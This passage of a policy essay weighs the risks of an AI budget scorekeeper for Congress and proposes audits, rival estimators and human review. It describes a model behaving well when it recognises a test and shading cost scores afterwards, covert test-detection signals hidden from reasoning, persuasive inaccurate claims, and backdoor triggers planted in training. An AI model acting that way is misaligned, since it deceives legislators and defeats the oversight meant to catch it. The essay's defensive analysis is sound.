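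Researchers have also looked for the distinction inside models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models. In all six, a classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This activity therefore carries some information about the difference, though a classifier scoring 0.7 still makes many mistakes.

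Donnelly and colleagues studied whether such methods could catch a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, and to leave any mention of testing out of its reasoning. They then applied three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity, without supplying the sign's meaning. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear. The researchers considered this an easy case because their model relied on obvious clues.

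The model put the sign on nearly all questions from a standard multiple-choice exam but on far fewer ordinary conversations. That is mildly encouraging for a legislature, because shadow scoring uses real bills, which contain few clues that they are part of a test. But a system might still learn from news reports or its own instructions that its scores had become official, so it could score honestly throughout the trial and begin shading its scores afterwards. The legislature would have to keep mixing invented bills with real ones after the appointment, and make the invented ones realistic enough that the system couldn't tell the difference.

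No one has observed an AI model shading a cost estimate for its own purposes. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic largely ruled out the possibility that Opus 4.6 would sabotage government decisions, partly because doing so would take frequent actions in many settings and because legislatures are slow to adopt new technology. Both reasons make sense for a chatbot that officials consult occasionally, though Anthropic was judging its own product. Neither would apply to an AI scorekeeper, since a few shaded scores a year could be enough and the legislature would already have adopted it. Anthropic lists heavy government reliance on a language model for high-stakes decisions among the developments that would undermine its assessment.

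### Persuading members as well as scoring bills

An AI scorekeeper would also have to explain its scores, and AI systems are now very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters on a 100-point scale. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence,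 and talking to the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Under those limits it did no better than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to suspect a lie.

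Among participants who returned five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline may not matter much for a cost estimate, because a member of Congress needs to believe the explanation only until the vote.

The experiments are weaker evidence about Congress than about the public. The participants were paid volunteers who discussed general policies online with strangers. Budget committee staff know the subject better, and the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue. But a scorekeeper would have an official reputation, which none of the AI persuaders had. No one has tested whether an AI system can talk legislators into accepting a false score. A legislature could reduce the risk by limiting the system to short written explanations and asking people to testify about large bills.

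### The developer or owner

AI companies lobby Congress like other companies, and members discount what they say. Suppose Congress is considering a tax credit for data centers that would cost $60 billion. If an AI company's lobbyist puts the cost at $50 billion, opponents will point out that she works for the company. But if the company's model is the official scorekeeper, a small change in how it predicts business investment would make $50 billion the official cost.

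The developer could bias the model toward the credit without telling it to favor the credit, either by training it on more studies that support the developer's view or by failing to correct an error that helps the credit. Employees who made the change might believe that it improved the model. The legislature's tests could catch a large shift in the scores of tax credits, but a shift confined to data center credits would affect very few test bills.

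Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access. The supplier of a model used as a scorekeeper could likewise decide which questions the model will answer. If the supplier kept it from estimating the revenue from a tax on AI services, for example, supporters of the tax would have no official number to quote.

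The model's owner would also gain commercial power as human staff left. It could raise its price or threaten to withdraw the model shortly before a major budget deadline. A trusted supplier with no replacement could do this as ordinary business conduct, without distorting any estimate.

Anthropic says it is much less able to monitor its models' use by outside organizations than their use inside the company. That protects legislators' confidential drafts but makes it harder for a developer to notice when someone else misuses the model. No one has observed a developer altering a model to change a government's cost estimate. A company caught doing so would probably lose many other customers, but the chance of discovery matters more here than the size of the penalty.

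### The party in power

A majority can already publish its own estimate of a bill, but the minority can ignore it. If the majority could influence the trusted scorekeeper's estimate instead, it could use a reputation built under both parties, and the minority would have trouble explaining why it no longer believed the numbers.

The closest real case involved an executive branch official, Richard Foster, the chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare. In 2003, while Congress was debating the Medicare drug benefit, members asked Foster for cost estimates. His superior, Thomas Scully, ordered him not to provide them without permission. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services Chief Actuary's Communications with Congress* (2004) reports that Scully told a committee aide he would fire Foster "so fast his head would spin" if he released certain information.

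The withheld estimates were more than $100 billion above what Congress seemed willing to accept, according to California Healthline's *CMS Actuary Confirms He Was Ordered To Withhold From Lawmakers Cost Estimates*. HME News (2004) gives the cost cited in the debate as $400 billion. After the bill passed, OMB put the cost at $534 billion. The benefit later cost less than forecasters expected, so Foster's estimates were probably too high. But members voted without a figure the administration had.

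The investigators found no sign that Scully objected to Foster's methods. Foster had better legal protection than CBO's director, since by law he could be removed only for cause. GAO concluded that the health department could not lawfully pay Scully's salary for the time he was silencing Foster, and recommended that the department recover the money. Lawyers at the health and justice departments thought that applying the law this way would be unconstitutional. GAO issued its opinion nine months after the president signed the bill.

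Scully could keep Foster's estimates from Congress but did not get him to change them. An administrator with access to an AI system's instructions could change the estimate itself. The system would have no job to lose, so threats would not work, but it also would not write worried emails to colleagues or confirm the story to a reporter, as Foster did.

An administration can also withhold data a scorekeeper needs. When CBO estimated the cost of the war with Iran in September 2026, the Defense Department declined to answer its request for information, a break from norms according to Boston 25 News' *Iran war has cost the US more than $38B, budget office says*. CBO used public reports and government databases instead and warned of considerable uncertainty. Its figure of more than $38 billion was close to the $37.5 billion the defense secretary had given the Senate, so the refusal seems to have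 done little damage this time. Selective refusal would do more damage. If an administration supplied full data on the programs it wanted to cut and little on the ones it liked, an AI scorekeeper might produce slanted scores even if no one tampered with the model.

OMB has shown interest in using AI to enforce the president's priorities. At a House hearing, a Democratic member asked its director, Russell Vought, about a tool to flag grants out of line with the administration's agenda. Vought replied that OMB was working on technology, including AI, to get a wider view of the government. FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants* reports that he said agency officials would still make the decisions, no such tool had flagged any grants, and he did not think the government had awarded a contract for one. He also argued that every administration aligns its grants with its own objectives. Vought's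 deputy, Eric Ueland, suggested at an event in April that AI could review executive orders and budget office memos for consistency with "presidential intent", according to FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee*.

An administration may legitimately sort some grants by political priority, which is a different task from estimating costs. The plans make it plausible that officials would also ask an AI system to apply political priorities if they could edit its instructions, but they don't show that anyone intends to interfere with CBO, which OMB does not control. No one has observed a government altering an AI estimator to favor its own bills.

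### An outside intruder

Legislators share confidential drafts with a scorekeeper they trust, which makes its files worth stealing. On November 6, 2025, CBO confirmed that its systems had been hacked that fall. Bloomberg Government's *US Congressional Budget Office Systems Hacked, Probe Underway* (2025) reported that CBO's network holds private communications with lawmakers and their staff about legislation, including national security matters. Axios' *Congressional Budget Office investigating hack of its systems* (2025) reported that the intruders could have read internal discussions of pending bills.

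Jodey Arrington blamed a "complex foreign actor" for the intrusion, according to The Record's *Congressional Budget Office implementing new security controls following cyberattack*. CBO did not confirm that a foreign actor was responsible and declined to say how the intruder got in, Newsday reported. None of these accounts suggests that anyone altered an estimate.

The intrusion was still expensive. Swagel told appropriators that cybersecurity costs, together with higher payroll costs, would force CBO to cut its staff from 274 positions to about 268 in 2026. That would leave fewer people to check estimates.

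An intruder who could write to the scorekeeper's system as well as read it could post a forged score on its official site, which might decide a vote before anyone noticed. The same forgery on an advocacy group's website would fool few people for long. If the scorekeeper were an AI, the intruder could also change a few inputs and have the system produce the false score along with a convincing explanation.

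A lobbyist with a stolen copy of the model could run thousands of versions of a tax provision through it and find the wording that scored lowest relative to its true cost. If the legislature published the model so that outsiders could reproduce its scores, anyone could do this, but opponents could also look for the same loopholes.

Finally, an intruder might tamper with the model's training so that it behaved normally until a particular phrase appeared in a bill. No one has observed such an attack on a scorekeeper. Anthropic says it has seen no successful attack of this kind and thinks one unlikely to succeed, but adds that its limited view of government use makes such behavior harder to test for.

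### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct check is for an independent team to recalculate a random sample of scores using inputs it chooses itself. The team should draw the sample after the scores are published, so that nobody knows in advance which ones it will check. The table shows the chance that a sample of CBO's 779 estimates from 2025 would include at least one shaded score.

| Shaded scores among 779 | Sample of 10 percent | Sample of 30 percent |
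|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 30 percent |
| 2 | 19 percent | 51 percent |
| 5 | 41 percent | 83 percent |
| 10 | 65 percent | 97 percent |

If someone shaded only one or two scores a year, a review of a small sample would probably miss them. Including a shaded score in the sample wouldn't by itself expose it, because two honest teams might easily differ by 10 percent on the same bill, so a gap of 5 percent wouldn't prove shading.

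Recalculating every score close to a budget limit would help, because those are the ones worth shading. Suppose there are 30 such scores over a few years, and the differences between the two teams' estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percent. The average difference would then have a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the scorekeeper had shaded all 30 by 5 points in the same direction, the gap would be 2.7 times the standard error and hard to attribute to chance. This test doesn't require waiting for any of the laws to take effect, but it would miss a scorekeeper that shaded only one bill in 30.

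Recalculating scores takes skilled analysts. If each score took one analyst two weeks, a 10 percent sample would occupy three or four analysts for a year, and a 30 percent sample about ten. CBO's 2027 budget request implies average pay and benefits of about $233,000 per full-time position, so the 30 percent sample would cost around $2.4 million a year. Congress would also have to give the analysts access to the confidential data behind the scores.

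Rival estimators could score the same bills, provided they used different models and suppliers and chose their own assumptions. If the official score were $475 billion and three rivals' estimates fell between $495 billion and $510 billion, reporters would ask why before the vote. But each rival with access to tax records and unpublished drafts would give intruders another place to break in. One score would also have to remain official, with the rest serving as warnings.

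A ban on one system both drafting and scoring would prevent exploitation through drafting advice, but it would also deprive drafters of the best guide to how their bill will score. A separate drafting system would have to guess at scores, so committees would discover more problems at the last minute. The ban would be useless if the drafting system were a copy of the scoring model under another name. A narrower rule would let the scoring system give preliminary estimates of text that staff had written but forbid it to propose text, and would require a log that the committee's senior members from both parties could read.

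Keeping skilled human analysts is probably the most important safeguard, since the others depend on people who can tell a good estimate from a bad one. Forty analysts would cost about $9 million a year at CBO's average. If they only approved the AI system's work, they would gradually lose the ability to do it themselves, so they would have to score perhaps one bill in ten without help, which would be slower. A legislature that adopted the system to save money would be tempted to cut these analysts first, particularly after several years without a scandal.

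Congress could also limit what a score can trigger. One possible rule would require a human panel to review any score within 5 percent of a limit before it could settle whether the bill complied. With a limit of $490 billion, the panel would review any score between about $466 billion and $515 billion, including the false $475 billion. An exploiter could still avoid review by publishing a score of about $465 billion, but that would take a larger understatement, of 7 percent. The rule would also delay honest bills near the limit, and the parties would fight over who sat on the panel. If reviews took too long, the majority would have a good excuse to waive the rule.

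### Whether people are any safer

Human scorekeepers can be exploited in all of these ways too. An analyst may have political aims and hide them. A majority can choose CBO's director, and in 2003 an official suppressed an actuary's estimates despite a law protecting the actuary. The 2025 intruder broke into an office that relied on people. Legislators cannot run the party-label test on an analyst without her noticing, or examine every instruction her boss has given her. On this argument, an AI scorekeeper would bring the risks Congress already accepts, but with better ways to test for them.

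The argument is persuasive for unintended slant but weaker for deliberate exploitation. A slant that comes from training data should appear in tests whether or not the model recognizes them, because nothing is trying to hide it. A system that shaded scores on purpose would have a reason to score fairly whenever it recognized a test, and a developer or party could wait to alter the system until the tests were over.

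Having many people produce the estimates also gives some protection, partly because people sometimes speak out, as Foster did. A CBO analyst who wanted to shade the estimate for a health bill would have to get it past several colleagues, and she would have no influence over the defense estimates. A single AI system could shade both, and changing one set of instructions could affect every score on the same day.

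A fair test would compare an AI system that has safeguards with CBO as it works today, where a typical estimate gets only internal review. CBO could begin having a second team recalculate randomly chosen estimates now, and the results would show how far two honest human teams usually differ. Without that figure, nobody could say whether a 5 percent gap between an AI system's score and a human team's was suspicious.
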